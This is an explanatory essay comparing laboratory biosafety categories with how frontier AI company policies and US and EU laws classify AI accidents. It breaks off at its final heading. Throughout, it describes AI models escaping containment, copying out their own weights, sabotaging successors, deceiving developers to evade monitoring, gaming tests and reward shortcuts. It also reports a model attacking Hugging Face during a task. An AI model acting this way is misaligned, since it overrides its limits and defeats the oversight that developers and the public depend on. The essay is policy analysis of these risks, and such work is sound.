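# What Counts as an Accident in Frontier AI Development

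## What laboratory biosafety covers

Laboratory biosafety is the set of practices people use to work with dangerous organisms without becoming infected or letting the organisms escape. It has agreed definitions, four levels of precautions, and a long but incomplete record of incidents. Some companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have patterned their AI safety levels on this scale, with stricter precautions for higher levels of risk.

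AI safety levels borrow the form of biosafety levels more than their content. They mostly concern people who would misuse or steal a model, whereas biosafety deals with accidents. Here, an accident in AI development is an event in which a developer's work causes harm or endangers others, though no person intended that result. Biologists have had to distinguish such events from theft and misuse for decades, and their method is a reasonable place to start.

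### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use oversight

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses "biorisk management" as an umbrella term for handling the dangers of biological research. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) names biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research as the three pillars of biorisk management. The framework is still current, and in February 2026 WHO issued *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* to help people apply it.

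WHO defines biosafety as the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent "unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release". Biosecurity consists of measures to protect, control and account for biological agents and related equipment, data, skills and information, to prevent unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion or release. Dual-use research is done for peaceful ends but could yield knowledge, methods or products that somebody might deliberately use to cause harm, and oversight means reviewing such work for that possibility.

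A single experiment can raise biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use concerns. Suppose a laboratory studies how an influenza virus passes between ferrets. It is a biosafety failure if a technician breathes in the virus, and a biosecurity failure if a visitor steals a vial. If the team publishes its method and a stranger elsewhere uses it to make a weapon, nothing has gone wrong inside the laboratory, and only a review of the research could have caught the problem. According to WHO, gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits, raises all three concerns when it is likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The pillars are therefore categories of routes to harm, and one project may need precautions against every route.

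The distinction between biosafety and biosecurity depends mostly, but not entirely, on intention. WHO's glossary puts loss under biosecurity, though loss can be accidental. WHO also refers to "inadvertent" as well as deliberate misuse.

The glossary also distinguishes accidents from incidents. An accident is an unintended occurrence that results in harm, while an incident is one that exposes laboratory staff to an organism or releases it, or could have done so, whether or not harm follows. If a needle pierces a glove but not the skin, WHO classes the event as an incident. Safety engineers would call it a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. The AI sense of "accident" given above overlaps with both terms, because it includes events that endanger people without hurting them.

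### Biosafety Levels 1 to 4

The best-known scale of precautions comes from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a US manual now in its sixth edition. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish it with the National Institutes of Health, and the first edition appeared in 1984. The manual is advisory, and its editors write in the foreword that they do not intend it as regulation, though they recognise that some people use it that way.

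The fifth edition of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* ranks Biosafety Levels (BSLs) by how much they protect staff, the environment and the community. Each level is a set of precautions rather than a class of germs. For BSL-1 and BSL-2, the table below follows North Dakota State University's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*, a chart based on the same edition.

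| Level | Organisms it suits | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Ordinary good practice at an open bench with a sink; coat and gloves |
| BSL-2 | Organisms that cause human disease, chiefly through cuts, swallowing or contact with the eyes, nose and mouth | BSL-1 practice plus limited access, warning signs, care with needles and blades, and safety cabinets for work that splashes or makes aerosols |
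| BSL-3 | Organisms that can spread through the air and cause serious or lethal disease | BSL-2 practice plus handling of all infectious material inside cabinets, respirators where needed, and controlled airflow |
| BSL-4 | Organisms that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease through the air, with no vaccine or treatment | BSL-3 practice plus air-supplied body suits or fully sealed cabinets, in an isolated zone or building |

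Laboratories put a biosafety level into practice through a list of local rules. For instance, the BSL-3 rules in Winston-Salem State University's *Consideration for handling potential SARS-CoV-2 samples* call for specific training, supervision by competent scientists, respirators, and steam sterilisation of waste before disposal.

Biologists classify organisms into risk groups by how dangerous they are to individuals and communities. Risk groups correlate with the biosafety levels in the table but do not equate to them, according to training material from the University of Illinois, so the organism alone does not determine the level. In a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, WHO blamed earlier editions for encouraging readers to confuse the two, and explained that the actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people who carry it out.

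The procedure matters because it changes how much of the organism is present and how it can spread. Infected blood in a sealed tube is a modest danger, but spinning it at high speed in a faulty centrifuge turns it into a mist. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US guidance allowed laboratories to run routine diagnostic tests on patient swabs at BSL-2 but called for BSL-3 when they grew the same virus in culture. CDC's criteria for the levels therefore include the nature of the work as well as infectivity, severity of disease and transmissibility. AI developers could copy this practice of grading the activity along with the material.

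The assessment comes before the work. According to Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022), a trade-press account of the sixth edition, a laboratory chooses its level and has its safeguards reviewed before research begins. The whole sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. Identify the hazards of the organism.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedure.
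3. Choose the level, and add any extra precautions that the particular job needs.
4. Go over the plan with a biosafety professional or other experts.
5. Check that staff are proficient and that the equipment works.
6. Revisit the assessment regularly, since staff, methods and knowledge of the organism all change.

CDC describes the core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means that assessors start from the experiment's written plan. The editors justify this approach by saying that no single document could list every combination of risk and remedy in advance.

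### Exposure and release

A laboratory accident can be an exposure, in which a worker comes into contact with the organism and may fall ill, or a release, in which the organism gets out of the building. Gloves, respirators and good technique guard mainly against exposure, while ventilation, filters and drains guard mainly against release, so an investigator needs to know which happened.

The natural epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was over by mid-2003. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) traces six later infections, in 2003 and 2004, to exposures in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Singapore patient was a graduate student who was preparing West Nile virus samples in a BSL-3 laboratory, and the samples were contaminated with the SARS virus. Investigators found poor records, defective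 equipment and too little training. None of his 84 contacts at home, at work and in hospital caught the disease.

The Taipei case happened in a BSL-4 laboratory. A military scientist found a leaking waste bag while hurrying to catch a flight to a conference, and he cleaned up the spill inadequately and without proper protective equipment. He travelled while carrying the virus, but he too infected nobody else.

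The Beijing outbreak was worse, with eleven cases, and the authorities quarantined 747 people. Two students at the National Institute of Virology caught SARS independently in February 2004, apparently after one of them failed to inactivate a sample and contaminated the electron microscopy room. A third student, whose own work did not involve SARS, fell ill in March. Her mother caught the virus while nursing her and died. A hospital nurse also caught it from the student and passed it to five more people. A postdoctoral researcher was also infected.

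The 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, was a release from the start. In early April, workers at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours without it, and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and nearby housing. Most of the victims lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant, but animals fell ill as far as 60 kilometres away. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but Dhawan and colleagues treat the true toll as unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later.

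The release at Sverdlovsk was an accident rather than misuse, even though the plant was making a weapon, because nobody meant to spread anthrax over the city. The missing filter would have been just as dangerous in a vaccine factory. WHO's definition of biosafety depends on whether the exposure or release was intended, regardless of whether the work was legitimate.

Exposure can also turn into release when the disease is contagious, because an infected worker can spread it outside the laboratory. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) class all three SARS episodes as escapes beyond the building, even though Singapore and Taipei produced a single patient each. They acknowledge that laboratory-acquired infections and escapes are hard to separate when an infected person leaves the laboratory. Anthrax seldom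 passes between people, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak was largely limited to those exposed to the cloud.

A laboratory can also release an organism by shipping it in a product. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories in California shipped polio vaccine that still contained live virus, although it had passed the required safety tests. Dhawan and colleagues report 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths.

### How often it happens

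Blacksell and colleagues reviewed the laboratory infections and escapes reported worldwide from 2000 to 2021. They searched journals, infection databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German, and found 309 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal, from 51 pathogens. They also found 16 accidental escapes, 12 of which went beyond the building.

Procedural errors, a broad category that includes wearing the wrong protective equipment, poor training, mishandling specimens and sniffing a culture dish, were blamed for 69 per cent of the infections. Needlestick injuries and spills accounted for about 7 per cent each. Half of all the infections were *Salmonella* Typhimurium, and 109 of those came from one American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical laboratories. About four in five infections involved organisms in risk group 2, the second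 lowest of four groups, and only three infections involved organisms in risk group 4, the highest.

That last contrast is weaker evidence about the safety of high-containment laboratories than it seems. Far more people handle *Salmonella* than Ebola virus, and the review gives no figures for hours worked or samples handled, so readers can't compute a rate from it. Less care with organisms that seem harmless may also play a part, as the review suggests.

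A small number of escapes can still cause a lot of harm. One of the 16 escapes was at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, where expired disinfectant let *Brucella* bacteria out with the waste gas in 2019. The escape infected 10,528 people, about 34 times the total number of laboratory-acquired infections in the review.

The review probably captures a small part of the real total, because it depends on what people chose to publish, and severe events attract more attention. Nearly 79 per cent of the infections were in North America, which more likely reflects differences in reporting than greater carelessness there. Some laboratory infections are mistaken for ordinary ones when the disease is already circulating outside. The review also excluded exposures that made nobody ill, so it contains no near misses. It says its data may be "the tip of the iceberg". *Risk factors and mitigation strategies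 of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later search by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, covered the years to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than double the review's number. The three extra years can hardly account for all of the difference.

Where the law requires reports, infections make up a small share of recorded accidents. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories filed 639 release reports with the CDC between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of these, or about one in 58, involved an infection, and none led to a death or further spread. A search for published illnesses would miss nearly all of these releases. But few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

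### Measures that serve both safety and security

The definitions separate accidents from theft, but the same precautions often guard against both. This overlap is central to *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper argues that policymakers concerned with AI in biology have paid too much attention to deliberate misuse and too little to accidents. AI may bring more people into advanced biological work, including hobbyists and staff at poorly equipped laboratories who mean no harm but lack biosafety training.

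Tracking samples is the clearest example of a security measure that also improves safety. A laboratory that knows what is in each freezer, and who has opened it, will notice a theft sooner and keep untrained people away from material that could infect them. GovAI observes that safety measures also improve security, since training, near-miss reports and physical containment tend to reveal work that breaks the rules.

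In 2014, staff moving laboratories on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found old vials of variola virus, the cause of smallpox, in cold storage. Nobody fell ill. Blacksell and colleagues record the case as an accidental escape inside the building and trace it to weak inventories, but a thief could have found the vials just as easily, and nobody would have known they were missing.

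Safety and security can also conflict. For example, a freezer sign that names the virus inside warns cleaners but also helps a thief find it. ABSA, the biosafety professionals' association, notes in its *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* that the sixth edition of the US manual stresses balancing safety against security, or finding solutions that blend them. GovAI calls biosafety the foundation of a layered defence but does not offer it as a substitute for security against the worst deliberate attacks.

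### Some AI terms

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Weight theft, in which a person or state copies the weights without permission, resembles the theft of a culture from a laboratory freezer, except that the owner still has the original and nothing is missing from the inventory.

Developers train a model by first adjusting its weights until it predicts text well. They then usually add reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A person or an automatic checker scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, so if an unforeseen shortcut also scores well, training strengthens it. This is one source of misalignment,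 in which a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want.

In biology, "agent" means a microbe or a toxin, but in AI it means a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as code, files or the internet. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Agents also run commands during training, because they learn by acting. Containment here means the measures that keep the effects of those commands inside the area the developer has allowed, such as running them on a computer with no outside connection. An unauthorised action is a step outside the task, systems or permissions the agent was given.

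Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Some consist of written questions. Others give an agent tools and a target, because the only convincing way to learn whether it can break into a computer is to let it try.

Internal use means running a model inside the company that develops it, before or without public release. Staff may use the model to write software, analyse experiments or help train the next model, and it may need access to the company's code and computers to do this.

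## How company policies and laws classify AI accidents

Frontier AI developers publish policies that describe which dangers they watch for and what precautions they take before they train or release a model. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that cover some of the same subjects. These policies and laws place accidents under headings such as containment, security, misalignment, loss of control and serious incident, and none of them has a category called "accidents".

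How an accident is classified affects what a company investigates and what it must report. A company that treats an agent's escape as a security problem will look for better ways to contain the agent, while one that treats it as misalignment will also look at how it trained the model. Under a law that counts only deaths and injuries, a company need not report a near miss.

### Anthropic's first policy

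Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on the US Biosafety Levels, and each level added stricter measures to those below it:

- ASL-1 covered models that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a system that only plays chess.
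- ASL-2 covered the models of the day, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were no great help to an attacker.
- ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that had a low-level ability to act on their own.
- ASL-4 and above had no definition yet, only some early guesses.

Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. It explained in a footnote that "ASL-3", like "BSL-3", primarily named a set of precautions, though people would also use it for the models that needed them. It also acknowledged that ASLs differed greatly from biosafety levels, because the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built.

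Anthropic's policy divided the risks at each level into two classes. Deployment risks came from active use of a model, such as harm by users or misuse by the company's own staff. Containment risks came from "merely possessing" a powerful model. For example, someone might steal a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, or a model might be one that "autonomously escapes during internal use".

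Theft and escape shared a class because the precautions against both had to be ready at the same stage. Deployment measures governed when Anthropic could release a model, and containment measures governed when it could train one or continue training it. Both theft and escape become possible as soon as the weights exist, so both affect the decision to train. The grouping makes sense for scheduling precautions, but it is little help in working out how to prevent either event. A laboratory could similarly group the theft of a vial with the infection of a technician because both require a vial in the building.

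The containment measures for ASL-3 were mainly security measures. Anthropic would harden its systems until criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to get the weights, and until even a state could not take them without significant expense. It would also restrict knowledge of its training techniques to those who needed it. The reasoning behind this emphasis ran roughly as follows:

1. An ASL-3 model might show early signs of being able to copy itself. Anthropic's test for this was success on half of a set of tasks, with no human trying to stop the model.
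2. Such a model would be unlikely to survive for long in the real world, and unlikely to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights.
3. The model therefore posed no threat of breaking containment by itself.
4. A "malicious or careless actor" with a stolen copy could still cause a catastrophe. There was also a small risk that later improvements would allow the stolen model to survive and spread.
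5. The main job of containment was therefore to stop thieves.

This was a reasonable argument about the models of 2023, but Anthropic considered only one kind of escape, in which a model copies its weights to another computer and keeps itself running there. An agent can do damage outside the company without copying its weights anywhere. In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

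Version 1.0 did include a precaution against that kind of event, but listed it among the deployment measures. At ASL-3, Anthropic would log all inputs to and outputs from its models during internal use, including training, and keep the logs for at least 30 days. Staff would monitor the logs for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". The policy also described what amounts to an accident. Because methods for steering models are imperfect, a model might act against the intentions of its designers and users and cause a catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse" it.

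The policy also covered accidents in which a company trains a more dangerous model than it intended. Developers cannot determine a model's abilities from its training plan, and thorough tests take time. Anthropic promised to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and to set the tests to give warning with a sixfold margin. If a model reached the next level anyway, the policy required staff to lock down access to the weights immediately, convene the chief executive and the head of information security to consider deleting them, and write a detailed post-mortem.

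### Separate standards for deployment and security

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "ASL" had referred to both models and groups of safeguards, but now referred only to the safeguards. Anthropic listed dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and tied each to the safeguards it would require. These safeguards were grouped into two standards, one for deployment and one for security.

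On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes what it planned for each standard at ASL-3. The deployment safeguards had four layers:

- controls on who could use which version of the model;
- automatic filters that check requests and answers as the model produces them;
- slower, more detailed monitoring afterwards;
- a rapid response to new "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get round a model's refusals.

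Anthropic designed all four to prevent misuse, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The security plan listed many controls against intruders and dishonest staff. For instance, no one would have standing access to the weights, and anyone who needed them would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait.

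A model that escapes during internal use did not fit either standard very well. The list of security controls was written with human attackers in mind, though some of the controls would also hinder a model. For example, a research tool that gives staff no direct access to the weights also denies it to an agent working through that tool.

In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped treating the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as enough to put a model in ASL-3. That ability became a "checkpoint" that prompted more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought those abilities called for ASL-3 precautions. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, because progress might become too fast for the company to evaluate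 new risks.

The AI research threshold brought accidents back into Anthropic's policy. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the security standard, which was designed to prevent theft, so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. One of Anthropic's reasons concerned the AI R&D-4 threshold, which had required this standard for models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that the dangers at this threshold generally did not depend on weight theft and instead involved "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage".

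Once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to identify in writing the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But Anthropic said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like, so it still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

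### Arguments in place of levels

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect in July. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, as of mid-November, the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was its August risk report.

The new policy does not define future AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic explains in an appendix that it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for abilities that models do not have yet. It prefers to state what sort of argument a developer should be able to make and which actors the argument should address. It still uses "ASL-3" for its current protections. According to the changelog, in March 2025 Anthropic had already stopped promising to define each level before reaching the one below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped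 in discrete levels". For example, a model might be well ahead in chemistry but behind in autonomy, so a single level would misdescribe it.

Biologists also start from the particular experiment, but they kept the four biosafety levels, and a laboratory adjusts from there. Assessing a safety argument takes more judgment than checking whether a BSL-3 laboratory has the right airflow. Anthropic admits this difficulty, since developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

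Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel types. For both, a developer should show that neither using its products nor stealing its weights would make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This groups misuse with theft as two ways for an attacker to gain the same ability. The other two thresholds are "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" and "automated R&D".

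The threshold for misaligned systems applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has a moderate capacity to pursue goals by itself and to conceal what it is doing. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. At first it may be enough to show that the models are not capable of it. Later the argument would probably need several kinds of support:

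- restrictions and code review that limit the opportunities for sabotage;
- tests showing that the models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices;
- monitoring or restriction of what the models do inside the company;
- evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

This threshold is the closest any version of the policy comes to a category for accidents, but it excludes most of them. An agent that deletes a customer's records, or breaks into another company's computers to finish a task, has probably not made a global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Such an event would still be relevant as evidence of how the model tends to behave. The threshold also covers some events that are not accidents, because it applies whether someone directed the system towards sabotage "deliberately or inadvertently". For example,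 it covers an employee secretly training a model to sabotage its successors, which is misuse.

Anthropic separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. The strong argument against sabotage is a recommendation. Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. The company itself plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, and its monitoring, in a risk report every three to six months. These reports must cover some models it uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research fully autonomously.

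Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument through a chain of claims held with different degrees of confidence. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It argues that its safeguards are likely to limit the harm from any remaining misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if that misalignment is pervasive. It addresses deliberately engineered misalignment in a separate claim. The safeguards include weight security, code review and sandboxing (running an agent's commands in an isolated environment). Weight security was a defence against theft in 2023, but here it also serves as a safeguard against accidents.

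The automated R&D threshold is met by models that could replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or by a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. A developer that reaches it should argue, among other things, that nobody has "deliberately or inadvertently trained" its models with dangerous goals, and should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, Zinner reports, it stated in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. These judgements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts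 for outsiders to check the second.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The policy has two thresholds, High and Critical. An appendix groups examples of safeguards into three categories: those against malicious users, those against a misaligned model, and security controls. To argue that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, OpenAI could show that the model cannot cause such harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that human and automated oversight would catch it in time.

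These headings sort precautions by the source of the danger. They are clearer than Anthropic's two classes from 2023 because they separate model escape from model theft. But the thresholds are still based on abilities, mostly ones that an attacker would want. The framework contains less about a moderately capable agent with too much access and a badly written instruction.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Much of the framework dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It now grouped its safeguards under three principles, according to Infosecurity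 Magazine. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour, alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security limits what a system can reach. OpenAI designed the new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour.

These principles have no separate heading for malicious users. OpenAI returns to such users in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post that arranges precautions by stage of work. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. For internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external release, it protects against both misuse and misalignment. The post describes OpenAI's practice and is not a new edition of the framework. Its arrangement suits accidents better than the old one because an agent can do harm long before any outside user has access to it.

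The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without further precautions. One group of levels covers misuse, including weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and another covers machine-learning research. A third, which the company calls exploratory, covers misalignment, specifically models that reason well enough about their situation to undermine human control. As in Anthropic's version 2.0, the precautions include security measures, which protect the weights from theft, and deployment measures, which limit what a model can do in use. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the framework also calls for a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use.

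All three companies therefore recognise misalignment as a separate danger, defined by what a model can do or is inclined to do. None of them treats human error the same way, although it is the main recorded cause of laboratory infections. Anthropic's policy treats staff mistakes mainly as breaches of the policy itself. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

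### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act defines four kinds:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes a copy, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
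2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under this law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with certain weapons, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

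Only the fourth kind of incident can include a near miss. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's server during training, copies some files and hurts nobody. The law does not require a report if the agent made no attempt to deceive its developer and the damage is well below the threshold for a catastrophe, but it might require one if the agent hid its actions from the developer's monitoring software. The definition therefore covers the behaviour that most worries misalignment researchers, but leaves out ordinary unauthorised actions and careless configuration unless somebody gets hurt.

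SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must send the state summaries of these assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law penalises a company that breaks its own framework, so how strictly the law binds a company depends largely on what the company promises there.

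In its main policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. It addresses the narrower legal thresholds of laws like SB 53 in separate documents. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that its compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, relays the complaint along with a long reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who counts SB 53 among the points in the company's favour. If Calvin is right, a company can meet the duty to describe its approach to internal use while committing to very little.

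The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a "safety incident" broadly. The definition included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the theft, "inadvertent release" or escape of model weights. Such an event counted if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. For example, a technician who mistakenly uploaded model weights to a public website could have caused a reportable incident.

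Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. The final text, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. Sharing most definitions makes compliance easier, but adopting them meant dropping the list that came closest to what a biosafety officer would record.

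### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers these results whether the cause was a malicious user, a misaligned model or an engineer's mistake. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

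The Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, and such breaches include both theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies out its own weights. The Code groups the two, as Anthropic did in 2023, because in both cases the weights are somewhere they should not be and the authorities need to know quickly.

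Whether the Act covers internal use is disputed. The argument against is that the Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A recital, which is explanatory and not binding, adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes.

The main argument on the other side is that the same recital puts conditions on the exception. The internal process must not be essential to providing a product or service to others, and it must not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's public products might well fail the first condition. The Act also requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use, and the European Commission considers a model's life to start with its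 main training run.

The Act's wording seems to cover incidents inside a company if they involve a model that the company has released or uses to run a released product. It probably doesn't cover a research model that is used only inside the company and that no product depends on. Yet a company might have the most reason to hold back the model that worries it most, and an accident with that model could still affect the public.

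Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now proposes that US law go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that Anthropic previously argued for mandatory risk assessments of commercially released models. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, his new outline would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step. The assessment would come before the work starts, as a biosafety committee's review does. No legislature has adopted the proposal.

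### Where each text puts the main kinds of event

The table compares how the texts treat misuse, weight theft, misaligned action, human error and the accidental release of weights. An accidental release might happen when an employee uploads the weights to the wrong server. The company policies mostly cover this by implication, since controls against weight theft also make careless copying harder. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy came closest to naming it, with an ASL-2 measure to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

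| Text | Misuse | Weight theft | Misaligned action | Human error | Accidental release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Deployment risk | Containment risk | Escape is a containment risk; monitoring is a deployment measure | Procedure for training past a safety level by mistake | "Unsanctioned release", at ASL-2 |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Deployment standard | Security standard | Written argument once a model crosses a research threshold | No category | Covered by implication |
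| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Weapons and automated R&D thresholds | Same thresholds, as another route to the harm | Own threshold, for sabotage that makes global catastrophe more likely | Only if it gives a model dangerous goals or leads to sabotage | Covered by implication |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Safeguards against malicious users | Security controls | Safeguards against a misaligned model | No category | Covered by implication |
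| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Misuse levels | Security measures | Exploratory levels for misalignment | No category | Covered by implication |
| California's SB 53 | Reportable if a catastrophic risk causes harm | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable after injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Only through one of the four kinds of incident | Only through one of the four kinds of incident |
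| New York's RAISE Act, final text | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California; the 2025 bill named it |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Reportable if serious harm results | Five-day deadline for a serious breach | Reportable if serious harm results; five-day deadline for self-exfiltration | Reportable if serious harm results | Reportable if serious harm results |

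## How to decide whether an event counts as an accident

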